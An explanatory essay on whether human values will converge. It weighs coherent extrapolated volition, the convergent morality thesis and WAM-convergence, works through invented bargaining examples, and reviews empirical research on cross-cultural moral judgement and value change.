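Moral convergence matters for forecasts as well as for arguments about moral truth. If people's values eventually converge, it may not matter much who shapes the long-run future, because anyone in power would end up with roughly the same aims. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future. If values remain different, much more depends on whose values win and what bargains people strike.

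### Three theses about future values

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed giving a future superintelligent AI the goal of doing what humanity would want under better conditions. In his first example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition". Extrapolating Fred's volition further would mean working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had grown up longer in the company of other people. The AI would do this for everyone and act where the resulting wishes agreed.

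In this proposal, wishes cohere more when more people share them and hold them more strongly and clearly. A strong, settled preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. He regarded these rules as provisional.

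Here, people have to agree on what they wish to happen, but their reasons can differ. If people in A wished for an end to slaughter for the sake of the animals, and people in C wished for it for the sake of the butchers, their wishes would count as coherent. People in D might not have to share this wish. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed. Strong opposition from a small group could then be enough to prevent such harm.

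According to the convergent morality thesis, more than a tiny fraction of all possible minds, including ours, would value approximately the same things after ideal reflection. One proponent gives it a probability of about 75%, up from 60% two years earlier, and describes it as an empirical counterpart of moral realism. Someone who accepts it could treat whatever these minds converged on as the good, without believing in moral truths that are independent of what anyone thinks.

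Moorhouse and MacAskill's WAM-convergence concerns what people with power will actually come to understand and be motivated to do.

| Thesis | Who has to agree | What they have to agree on | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Human beings alive now | What they wish to happen | After idealised reflection |
| Convergent morality thesis | More than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours | What they value in the end | After idealised reflection |
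| WAM-convergence | Most people with power | What is in fact good, with the motivation to promote it | In the actual future, if conditions are reasonably good |

None of the three requires shared intuitions. People in A and B could satisfy any of them even if slaughter never came to seem wrong to people in B.

### Wanting to do whatever is best

WAM-convergence requires a particular kind of motivation. Suppose Alice gives money to poor families and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would keep giving to them even after learning that something else was better, she is motivated to do good *de re* ("of the thing"). If she would switch to the better option, she is motivated, at least in part, to do good *de dicto* ("of what is said"), meaning that she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be.

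Moorhouse and MacAskill ask for *de dicto* motivation because they think a mostly great future is hard to reach. In a companion essay, they argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they compare such a future to a small, distant island. People who care only about their favourite causes would reach it only if those causes happened to be the right ones.

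Two people can share this motivation and agree about nothing else. A woman in A and a man in D might both want to do whatever is best, yet she would close slaughterhouses and he would open them. Conversely, two people who would protect pigs no matter what they learned agree about pigs, but neither meets the condition.

It may also be rare. In Forethought's example, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to give your partner's interests special importance. You might well buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, would expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or would see their more reflective self as an unpleasant stranger.

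### Agreement about useful means

Forethought begins its case against expecting WAM-convergence with the agreement that already exists. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. An invented example shows how this agreement can disappear as people get richer.

Two groups have views about how a society should spend its resources. Both value health at 3 points per unit, up to 40 units, after which nobody can be any healthier. Beyond that, one group values only bliss and the other only achievement, each at 1 point per unit.

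| Resources and how people spend them | Score by the bliss group's values | Score by the achievement group's values |
|---|---|---|
| 30 units: all on health | 90 | 90 |
| 1,000 units: 40 on health, 960 on bliss | 1,080 | 120 |
| 1,000 units: 40 on health, 960 on achievement | 120 | 1,080 |
| 1,000 units: 40 on health, 480 each on bliss and achievement | 600 | 600 |

With 30 units, the two groups would draw up identical budgets. With 1,000, each group's ideal budget is worth 1,080 by its own values but 120, or 11% as much, by the other's. If they spend 40 units on health and split the rest evenly, the result is worth 600 to each group, or 56% of its ideal. The groups' values differed all along, but scarcity made them act the same way.

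The gap widens with wealth. With R units, where R is more than 40, a group's ideal is worth R + 80 to itself and still only 120 to the other group. At a million units, the second value is about 0.01% of the first.

The example makes the disagreement look larger than it is if most people want a mixture of things or can have enough of them. Even so, Forethought expects people to disagree eventually. Two groups might agree to cure the easily curable diseases first and then end extreme poverty, but after enough of these steps they could reach a point where a nearly ideal future for one group rules out a nearly ideal future for the other.

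### Whether better advice or greater wealth would help

People have done very little moral reflection so far, and future technology could let them do far more. Forethought accepts that AI systems will probably reason about ethics better than any human can. These systems could also correct the factual and logical errors that may explain much of the present disagreement.

But people could keep disagreeing even if they made no mistakes, as simulated agents do when they start from different judgements or reflect in different ways. People might also limit the advice they ask for. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and want to hear how to carry out their programme, not why it is misguided. Even good advice may fail to persuade someone if following the argument would take them thousands of years of thought. Forethought compares this to explaining why online privacy matters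 to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Greater wealth may not make everyone more altruistic, because some selfish desires may never run out. Someone could want to collect galaxies, or to see more and more shrines to himself. Some people expect wealth to have this effect because people who already have all the houses and holidays they want will spend what is left on others. Forethought points out that billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer.

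### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

Forethought then argues that WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange, because nothing guarantees that moral truths match what people already want. People might avoid learning the correct view if it would motivate them to act against their interests, or they might learn it and not be motivated to act on it.

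Realists don't have to accept that the moral truth would be so strange. Parfit thought that people already recognise some of it, such as that suffering is bad for the person who suffers. But that truth is little help in deciding how to use a galaxy, and Forethought's claim is about the best possible futures, which could be strange even if the truths about ordinary suffering are familiar.

If realism is false, there may be nothing to draw people to the same view. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another, relative to you, if you prefer it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences. It could not be accurate for everybody, because people's preferences differ in whose welfare they favour. Each of us, for example, cares especially about avoiding our own starvation.

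A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what an idealised version of you would prefer. The idealised versions of different people might agree, but Forethought doubts it because ethics has many "free parameters". These are questions that a complete moral view has to answer but that the facts and logic leave open, at least if there are no moral truths. They include

- which theory of well-being is right, and exactly which experiences are best;
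- whether anything matters besides well-being;
- how much of one good is worth a given amount of another;
- whether more of a good thing is always equally valuable, and if not, how quickly its value declines.

The process of idealisation has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give an intuition against a simple theory.

Suppose two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, and their answers to different questions are independent. They then have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. With twenty questions, the chance falls to 12%. Real answers are probably not independent, since people who share one view often share others, and some disagreements would matter little. But people can agree on most questions and still disagree about the ideal future.

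Differences in intuition are likely to matter here even between people who share their main principles. People in A and B both think suffering is bad, but they might have little except intuition to help them decide how many mild headaches are as bad as an hour of agony.

### Why some people still expect convergence

The proponent who gives the convergent morality thesis a 75% probability relies partly on how people reflect now. We often reach moral conclusions that we could have defended to our earlier selves, and we tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for longer. If we had to put someone in charge of the universe, we might care less about their current moral views than about whether they would work hard to find out what was right and then do it.

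Critics reply that this overlap shows only that humans share some assumptions and methods of reasoning, which may not be enough for full convergence. Conformity could also explain part of the overlap, in which case we should not expect to agree with societies we have never met.

The proponent also tentatively assigns a 40% chance that each human being would end up with significantly different values, a 15% chance that many humans would converge with one another but not with other minds, and a 45% chance that humans would converge with at least some aliens. The second possibility gets the lowest figure because it requires something special about human minds. Forethought also finds it the least plausible of the three, but because what humans have in common seems too vague to lead them all to the same narrow set of values. If humans do converge, something outside human nature is probably responsible,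 and it could affect aliens as well.

Part of the gap between the 45% and 75% figures may come from acausal trade, a second route to agreement in which minds that cannot communicate predict what each other would do and act as if they had struck a bargain. One critic objects that this is not convergence, because minds that already shared their values would not need to bargain. The objection seems right if the bargain only changes what the minds do. The proponent replies that seeing what other minds value might also affect a mind's own reflection, and that there may be no sharp distinction between trade and convergence.

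Yudkowsky had a further reason for hope: the wishes of people who care about everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, add up, while the wishes of groups who hate each other tend to cancel out. But people who care about everyone can still disagree about what is good for people, and this might be true of the bliss group and the achievement group. Yudkowsky also thought it possible that humanity, in the relevant sense, wants nothing coherent.

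People who expect to disagree about the answer might still agree on how to look for it. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people in A and D might both accept a procedure for extrapolating everyone's wishes. This is real agreement, and it could prevent a fight. But it is easier to reach before anyone knows the result, and people in A might regret it if the result were a slaughterhouse. Evidence also may not settle their dispute with people in D, whereas the scientists can expect it to settle theirs.

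### Whether people have idealised values to share

Coherent extrapolated volition and the convergent morality thesis both depend on what people would value after ideal reflection. There may be no single answer, even for one person.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, but aren't conscious. Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't yet understand, or he may have turned into an alien. If a person's values just are whatever their idealised self would value, no independent truth could settle which of these has happened.

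The same difficulty arises with more ordinary kinds of reflection. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Before we can say what an altruist would value after ideal reflection, we have to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. We could decide based on her present attitudes, but they may conflict. We could ask what she would decide if she were idealised, but that is circular, like insisting on using the best voting system in a vote to choose the best voting system.

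Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing them. Some choices are still better than others. If hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, he can reasonably regard doing that as a mistake by his own standards, even if those selves disagree about much else.

Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what ideal reflection would be like in practice. He imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where you could experiment on copies of yourself, for example to learn what you would value if you had started reading Parfit or Singer before the blog LessWrong. You would still have to decide whom to invite, which arguments to hear first and whether to alter your own mind. You might also care less about urgent problems in a place that had none. If different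 decisions led you to different values, and nothing else about you favoured one result over another, Gloor would call your values "under-defined".

Parfit pictured moral philosophers climbing a single mountain, but Gloor thinks there are probably several. He compares morality to athletic fitness, which can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. Someone can train for marathons with complete conviction while knowing that sprinters are fit too. Similarly, someone can devote her life to a moral view without expecting all reasonable people to come to share it.

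If this is right, "A and D would agree after ideal reflection" may be true for some ways of reflecting and false for others. We would then have to ask how many reasonable ways of reflecting lead to agreement. Agreement would be a good basis for saying that people share a value if it appeared under nearly all of these ways, but not if it depended on the order in which people read two books.

Gloor's view also bears on Forethought's suggestion that we act as though humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge, partly because, if they did, the future would be worth more and we could do more to improve it. This is a reason to act on the assumption of convergence, but it does not make convergence more likely. Gloor discusses a similar wager on moral realism and argues that it has a drawback for people who already have firm moral convictions, because they would have to hold back from something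 they think worth fighting for while they reflected further.

### Whether compromise could replace shared values

Forethought thinks a mostly great future is more likely to come from compromise than from WAM-convergence. Perhaps only a small minority would reach the correct moral view and act on it, but they could bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar utopia, while a few want as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. If most people got the Milky Way and the few got all the other reachable galaxies, both sides would have nearly everything they wanted.

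The bliss group and the achievement group cannot make this bargain, because each values every additional unit as much as the last. They could do better than an even split if one activity produced both bliss and achievement. Suppose each unit they put into a joint project, such as blissful scientific research, yields 0.9 points of bliss and 0.9 of achievement. If they put 960 units into it, each group scores 120 + 864 = 984, or 91% of its ideal.

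Similar values do not always make compromise easier. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob by most ordinary measures, but she would probably gain more from a bargain with Claudia, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

Compromise can also fail if too few people have power, because it is then less likely that any of them holds the correct view. Or a majority might ban something that only a minority values. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on some of the best experiences people can buy. He estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. His estimate in an earlier book was below 1%,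 and he raised it partly because of the possibility of compromise.

With compromise, people may not all need to share the same values, but somebody still has to hold the right ones. Forethought thinks that if nobody were trying to do what is best, it would take an extraordinary coincidence, or some special explanation, for the future to turn out nearly as well as possible. People would still produce some good things as means to other ends, but probably fewer, just as someone who buys books because they are useful will own fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

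### Threats

People who know each other's values can use them for extortion as well as trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

Threats are especially dangerous if producing bad things takes fewer resources than producing good ones. Suppose the bliss group and the achievement group have split their resources evenly, so each scores the result at 600. A unit of resources can also produce misery, which is worth −100 to the bliss group and nothing to the achievement group. The achievement group threatens to spend 6 of its 480 units on misery unless the bliss group hands over its entire share. The bliss group's score would fall from 600 to 0 if the threat were carried out, but only to the 120 points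 from health if it gave in. A group known never to give in might not be threatened, but it would suffer badly if it met someone who carried out threats regardless.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts a related objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, and one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator if they fail to agree. One per cent of them want to create a hell for everyone else, which the other 99% regard as 100 times as bad as their shared heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −100, the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 if talks fail. They would do better to get nothing and give the 1% everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random dictator as the fallback for bargaining.

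Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. How much a compromise protects them therefore depends heavily on the bargaining rules. A shared judgement that extortion is wrong would help if the people tempted to extort others held it too.

### Which agreement is enough for which purpose

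Someone who only wants to predict what people will do can sometimes rely on their present conduct. When there are 30 units to spend, a forecaster can predict what both groups will buy without knowing which group is which, but the forecast fails once there are more than 40. Knowing why people value what they now buy helps to predict how they will behave in a much richer world. Their moral judgements may be less informative, since many people who condemn eating meat still eat it.

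Universal agreement can be a worse prospect than disagreement with a good bargain, because people may agree on the wrong thing. Suppose that, once people are healthy, only bliss matters. The future is then worth 1,080 if everyone converges on bliss and 120 if everyone converges on achievement. If they are certain to converge on one or the other, with a probability p that it is bliss, the expected value is 120 + 960p. Disagreeing and splitting the resources would give them 600, so convergence is better only if p is above 50%. If they could pursue the joint project instead, which is worth 984, p would have to be above 90%.

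Measuring a future against the best one possible can also make it sound bleaker than it is. Moorhouse, answering readers' questions in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, points out that a world that achieved a tiny fraction of what is possible might still be wildly better than ours. In the example, even the bliss group would prefer the rich world devoted to achievement (120) to the poor world in which everyone agreed (90). Moorhouse also thinks someone with modest demands could coherently expect to be satisfied with the future without expecting many others to share her values. She might only need her own neighbourhood to be as she likes it and the rest of the universe to contain nothing she finds repugnant.

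An arrangement can be stable without any agreement in values if nobody can break it. Forethought thinks that superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. These would also hold people to terms they accepted before reflecting much, which could be a serious disadvantage. Without such contracts, people need their own continuing reasons to keep the arrangement, though not necessarily the same reasons. Health remains the best use of the first 40 units for both groups however rich they become, so that spending is secure, but the policy of spending everything on health is not.

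To count as sharing values, people have to agree, on reflection, about what is good for its own sake, and be disposed to choose accordingly when useful things are no longer scarce. The two groups fail this test even while their budgets are identical. People who share only a desire to do whatever is best also fail it until they agree on what that is.

Values can pass the test without shared intuitions, but this may be hard in an unfamiliar future. If the descendants of A and B agreed about which beings matter and how much, their values would count as convergent even if only A's descendants recoiled at the sight of a knife. But they may have to judge cases far stranger than a pig that cannot suffer. Forethought mentions digital minds that people could design to enjoy being servants. A's descendants might find this repugnant, while B's might see no harm in it because nobody suffers. They would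 then need to agree on how much their reactions should count.

How closely values must agree to count as convergent depends on what each side would lose if the other got its way. Two hedonists who disagree about which experiences are best share a value in the everyday sense, and in a poor world they could work together all their lives. But if each thinks the other's favourite experience is worthless, in a rich world their values are no closer than those of the bliss group and the achievement group.

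## How moral convergence can be measured, and what has been found

Forecasts about shared values would be easier to judge if we knew whether people are converging now. To find out, researchers have to decide which kind of agreement to measure, then measure how far apart people are at two or more times.

### What researchers can record

| Level | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Quick answers to short cases | A quick answer may repeat a judgement the person made long ago |
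| Considered judgement | Private answers after people have had information, time and discussion | People may have copied the group, or heard only one side |
| Reason | The arguments people accept, and their verdicts where different reasons support different answers | People may make up reasons afterwards |
| Action | What people do when it costs them something | Price, habit or fear may explain it |

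Most surveys record only verdicts. If a website asks whether someone should push a man off a footbridge, one visitor may answer from a gut reaction and another from a theory she learnt at university. It might be better to ask both whether the act seems wrong and whether the person thinks it is wrong. People in community B would say that slaughter doesn't seem wrong but that they think it is.

Asking people for their reasons does not always reveal why they hold a moral view. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes research on "moral dumbfounding", in which people immediately condemn acts such as consensual incest between siblings but cannot state any principle that explains why. Researchers can also ask people which arguments apply to which opinions. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* compares the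 answers of people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. But people can agree that concern about harm supports a ban on slaughter and still disagree about the ban. Giving people new cases in which different reasons support different judgements can help show which reasons they actually use.

Conduct is harder to fake than stated views, but we usually can't tell why people act as they do without changing their incentives. Ethicists' diets, for example, are a poor guide to their views on meat.

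### Agreement beyond chance

Two communities can give the same verdict on most acts and still agree no more than would be expected by chance. Suppose they judge the same 100 acts, each approves of 90 and forbids ten, and they give the same verdict on 82. If each had chosen its ten forbidden acts at random, we would expect both to approve of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the acts and both to forbid 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which also makes 82.

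Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the agreement is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. Here it is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Both communities are permissive, but knowing which acts one forbids would not help us guess which acts the other forbids.

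| Acts judged | Each approves of | Same verdict on | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 82 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 190 | 90 | 172 | 95 | 0.81 |

The last row uses the same acts as the first, plus 90 that both communities forbid, such as poisoning a well for fun. Kappa rises from 0 to 0.81 although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher can therefore make two societies look much more alike by adding acts that hardly anyone would defend. Researchers who want to measure convergence over time have to keep the list of acts the same.

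Kappa also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose people in A and D rank 100 acts in the same order, but A forbids the worst 40 and D only the worst 10. They give the same verdict on 70 acts, where 58 would be expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.29. A rank correlation, which compares the two orders, would be a perfect 1. The ranks are the better measure of whether A and D find the same things troubling, but a legislator deciding what to ban needs to know about the verdicts.

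Careless answers make people look further apart than they are. If two people hold identical views but each ticks the wrong one of two boxes 20% of the time, their answers will match in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A person who took the survey twice would match her own earlier answers equally often, so researchers can estimate this error by asking the same people again.

### Trolley cases around the world

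Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses to three trolley cases, collected online in ten languages. On average across countries, 81% of participants would divert the trolley onto a side track, 72% would do so in the version where the track loops back, and 51% would push the man off the footbridge. The order of the three cases, from most to least support, was the same in all 42 countries.

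The percentages varied considerably between countries, especially for the footbridge. The average there was close to half, so whether most participants would push the man depended on the country. Countries can therefore agree about which sacrifice is easiest to accept but disagree about whether to accept one, much as A and D agreed about the order of the 100 acts.

Awad and colleagues suggest that how easily people can form new relationships explains some of this variation. Other research has found that people who would sacrifice one person to save five seem less trustworthy to others, which could matter more where friends are hard to replace. In the 23 countries with data on how easily people form new relationships, the correlation between this measure and willingness to sacrifice was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the case. Where new relationships are hard to form, people may be hiding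 an unpopular opinion, or they may sincerely find the sacrifice unthinkable. It would be a difference in intuition or judgement only if they were sincere.

*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports a result that fits this explanation poorly. People in a farming population in Nicaragua readily accepted such sacrifices, although people in such small societies usually know one another well and so might be expected to worry about their reputations.

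The common order is hard to interpret. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic features of human thinking, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence favouring this explanation over one based on cultural norms. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, and about a third were young men with a college education, so they may have had more in common with each other than with their neighbours. They were asked what the man at the switch should do, so they gave verdicts, from which we can only infer their intuitions.

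Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested whether personal force and intention affect these verdicts. Personal force means, for example, pushing someone with your hands. Intention means that the victim's death is the means of saving the others and not a side effect. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped them into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, and asked them to rate the acceptability of a sacrifice from 1 to 9.

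Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters. In the United States, Joshua Greene and others had also found that personal force matters more when the death is intended. The evidence for this combined effect was less uniform. The table shows that evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the results are if the effect exists than if it does not. The researchers treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence.

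| Cluster | Fall in rating due to personal force | People in the test of the combined effect | Bayes factor for the combined effect | The same, including people who knew such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 323 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 690 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Western | 0.59 | 2,971 | 150 billion | Over 10³⁰ |

The combined effect may also exist in the East but have gone undetected, because the Eastern group was only a ninth the size of the Western group.

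The last column raises another problem. Over half of the original participants already knew dilemmas of this kind, and Bago and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis. They expected familiarity to weaken the effects, but the effects were as large or larger with these people included. In the Southern cluster, the combined effect almost doubled. People who have read about trolley problems may have learnt which distinctions are supposed to matter, in which case some of the agreement between countries comes from philosophy classes and the internet.

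### Accidents in ten societies

Trolley studies mostly reach people with computers. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

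Participants heard stories in which someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate, or the person had a motive for it. In others it was an accident, or the person had a reason to avoid it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation.

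Across all ten societies, intent or motive raised the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale about fivefold. The odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, which is in a part of the Pacific where some societies have norms against speculating about other people's reasons.

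The researchers found the disagreement because they varied the poisoner's state of mind, which is one way to look for different reasons behind a shared verdict. If they had asked only whether it is bad to poison a well, they would have found agreement everywhere.

The societies also agreed about some excuses. People in all of them were much more lenient towards someone who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone blocking the way to a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a great deal in Los Angeles but nothing on Yasawa. No society was more lenient towards an attacker who sincerely believed that hitting weak people was praiseworthy because it toughened them up.

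These comparisons use small samples of about 32 participants per society, each of whom heard four of the stories about intent. On average, only about 16 people in a society judged the deliberate or motivated version of any one story. The overall differences between societies are therefore more reliable than the result for any one story in one society, such as theft among the Himba.

The differences may also be smaller than they seem. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere sometimes judge only by what happened. Barrett and colleagues give the Western example of speeding, for which drivers are liable whether or not they meant to speed. People on Yasawa might treat a poisoned well as Californians treat speeding. Both groups would then judge by intention in some cases and by outcome in others, but disagree about which cases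 call for which.

### Whether national values are converging

The main evidence on how values change comes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries since 1981. Its questions include whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified, and which qualities children should learn.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and autonomy. His colleague Christian Welzel called the newer values "emancipative". *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that these values rose in surveys from 1981 to 2008 and continued to rise in the 2011–2014 round.

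Average support for liberal values can rise worldwide while countries move further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured the differences between countries directly, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each round of the survey. A rising standard deviation means that countries are diverging.

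Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who thought obedience important for children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

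The survey added countries over the years, which could have created a false appearance of divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries also grew further apart after the 1990s, though the change between the 2000s and the 2010s was not significant.

Neighbouring countries became more alike in their values even as values diverged worldwide. Wealth remained the best predictor of which countries had similar values, but the association between geographical closeness and similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.35. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend. These figures count every country equally, whatever its population, so they do not show whether two people chosen at random from the whole world are more or less likely to agree than in 1981.

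Divergence may be a stage on the way to convergence. Suppose 10% of people in two countries accept divorce in 1980. In the first country the figure rises to 50% in 2010 and 90% in 2040, then stays there. The second follows the same path thirty years later. The gap between them is 0 points in 1980, 40 in 2010 and 2040, and 0 in 2070. The slower divergence in recent rounds fits this pattern, but it fits a permanent gap equally well. Pakistan's answers about obedience do not fit the pattern, because they moved in the opposite direction from Australia's.

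*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) reports that Inglehart expected societies to move in the same direction along "parallel trajectories", rather than towards a single world culture. Talhelm proposes that wealth sometimes helps people to live by values they already had. Between 2000 and 2021, for example, the share of people in Hong Kong who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%. In Canada, where incomes grew by a similar amount, the share fell from 53% to 47%.

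Talhelm finds a similar pattern within China, where regions that historically grew rice tend to be more collectivist than regions that grew wheat. The correlation between rice farming and an index of collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though the rice regions' economies grew slightly more. With only about thirty provinces, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The index also includes measures such as how many people live alone or with their grandparents, which depend on housing and jobs as well as values.

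### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Most people in these surveys had not reflected at length before they answered. Professional philosophers have had more practice at reflecting, so their judgements might be steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

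Participants judged two trolley cases in random order. One involved a switch, and in the other someone pushed a person into the trolley's path or dropped them through a trapdoor. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier research, people were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge cases alike if they saw the footbridge case first. Philosophers who saw the cases in different orders also differed in whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

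The new experiment also included a choice between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read how many will be saved and the gamble when they read how many will die, although the outcomes are the same.

Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. This was true even of those who said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion before the experiment. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effects either.

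Fifteen seconds is far too short for wide reflective equilibrium, so the experiment cannot show that long reflection would fail. But many of the philosophers had already spent years on such questions, and their answers still depended on order, as did the verdicts of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents. An order effect can also make two groups appear to disagree only because they saw the questions in different orders. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order, as Awad and colleagues did.

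Surveys can also measure how far philosophers agree with each other. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran two, in 2009 and 2020, for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. The first had 931 respondents from leading departments, and the second had 1,785 from a broader group. The table gives the approximate percentages who accepted or leaned towards each view. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

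| Question | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or antirealism | 56%, 28% | 62%, 26% |
| Divert the trolley or not | 68%, 8% | 63%, 13% |
| Push the man off the footbridge or not | Not asked | 22%, 56% |
| Eating meat is ordinarily permissible or not | Not asked | 48%, 45% |

Philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured diverting the trolley by almost five to one but were about evenly divided over eating meat. The small changes between surveys may be partly due to differences in who took part. Most respondents worked in the English-speaking world or had trained in its philosophical tradition, so if they had agreed more, their similar education might have been the reason.

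### What discussion changes

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed deliberative polling to find out what ordinary people would think if they were better informed. Researchers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in moderated groups and put questions to experts. Afterwards, they repeat the survey.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues used such polls to distinguish two kinds of agreement. People agree substantively if they want the same policy. They can also agree about what is at issue, which means that they all place the policies along the same line and each prefers those nearer to their own favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

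Suppose three people rank three policies on slaughter: ban it, regulate it or leave it alone.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ban, regulate, leave alone | Ban, regulate, leave alone |
| Ben | Regulate, leave alone, ban | Regulate, leave alone, ban |
| Cat | Leave alone, ban, regulate | Leave alone, regulate, ban |

Before the discussion, two of the three people prefer a ban to regulation, two prefer regulation to leaving slaughter alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to a ban. Whichever option they choose, two of them would rather have another. Cat may think regulation is hypocritical, so slaughter should be either banned or accepted.

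Afterwards, Cat agrees with the others that the question is how much to protect animals, and that regulation is the middle option. Regulation now beats each alternative by two votes to one. All three still have different first choices, even though they now agree on what is at issue.

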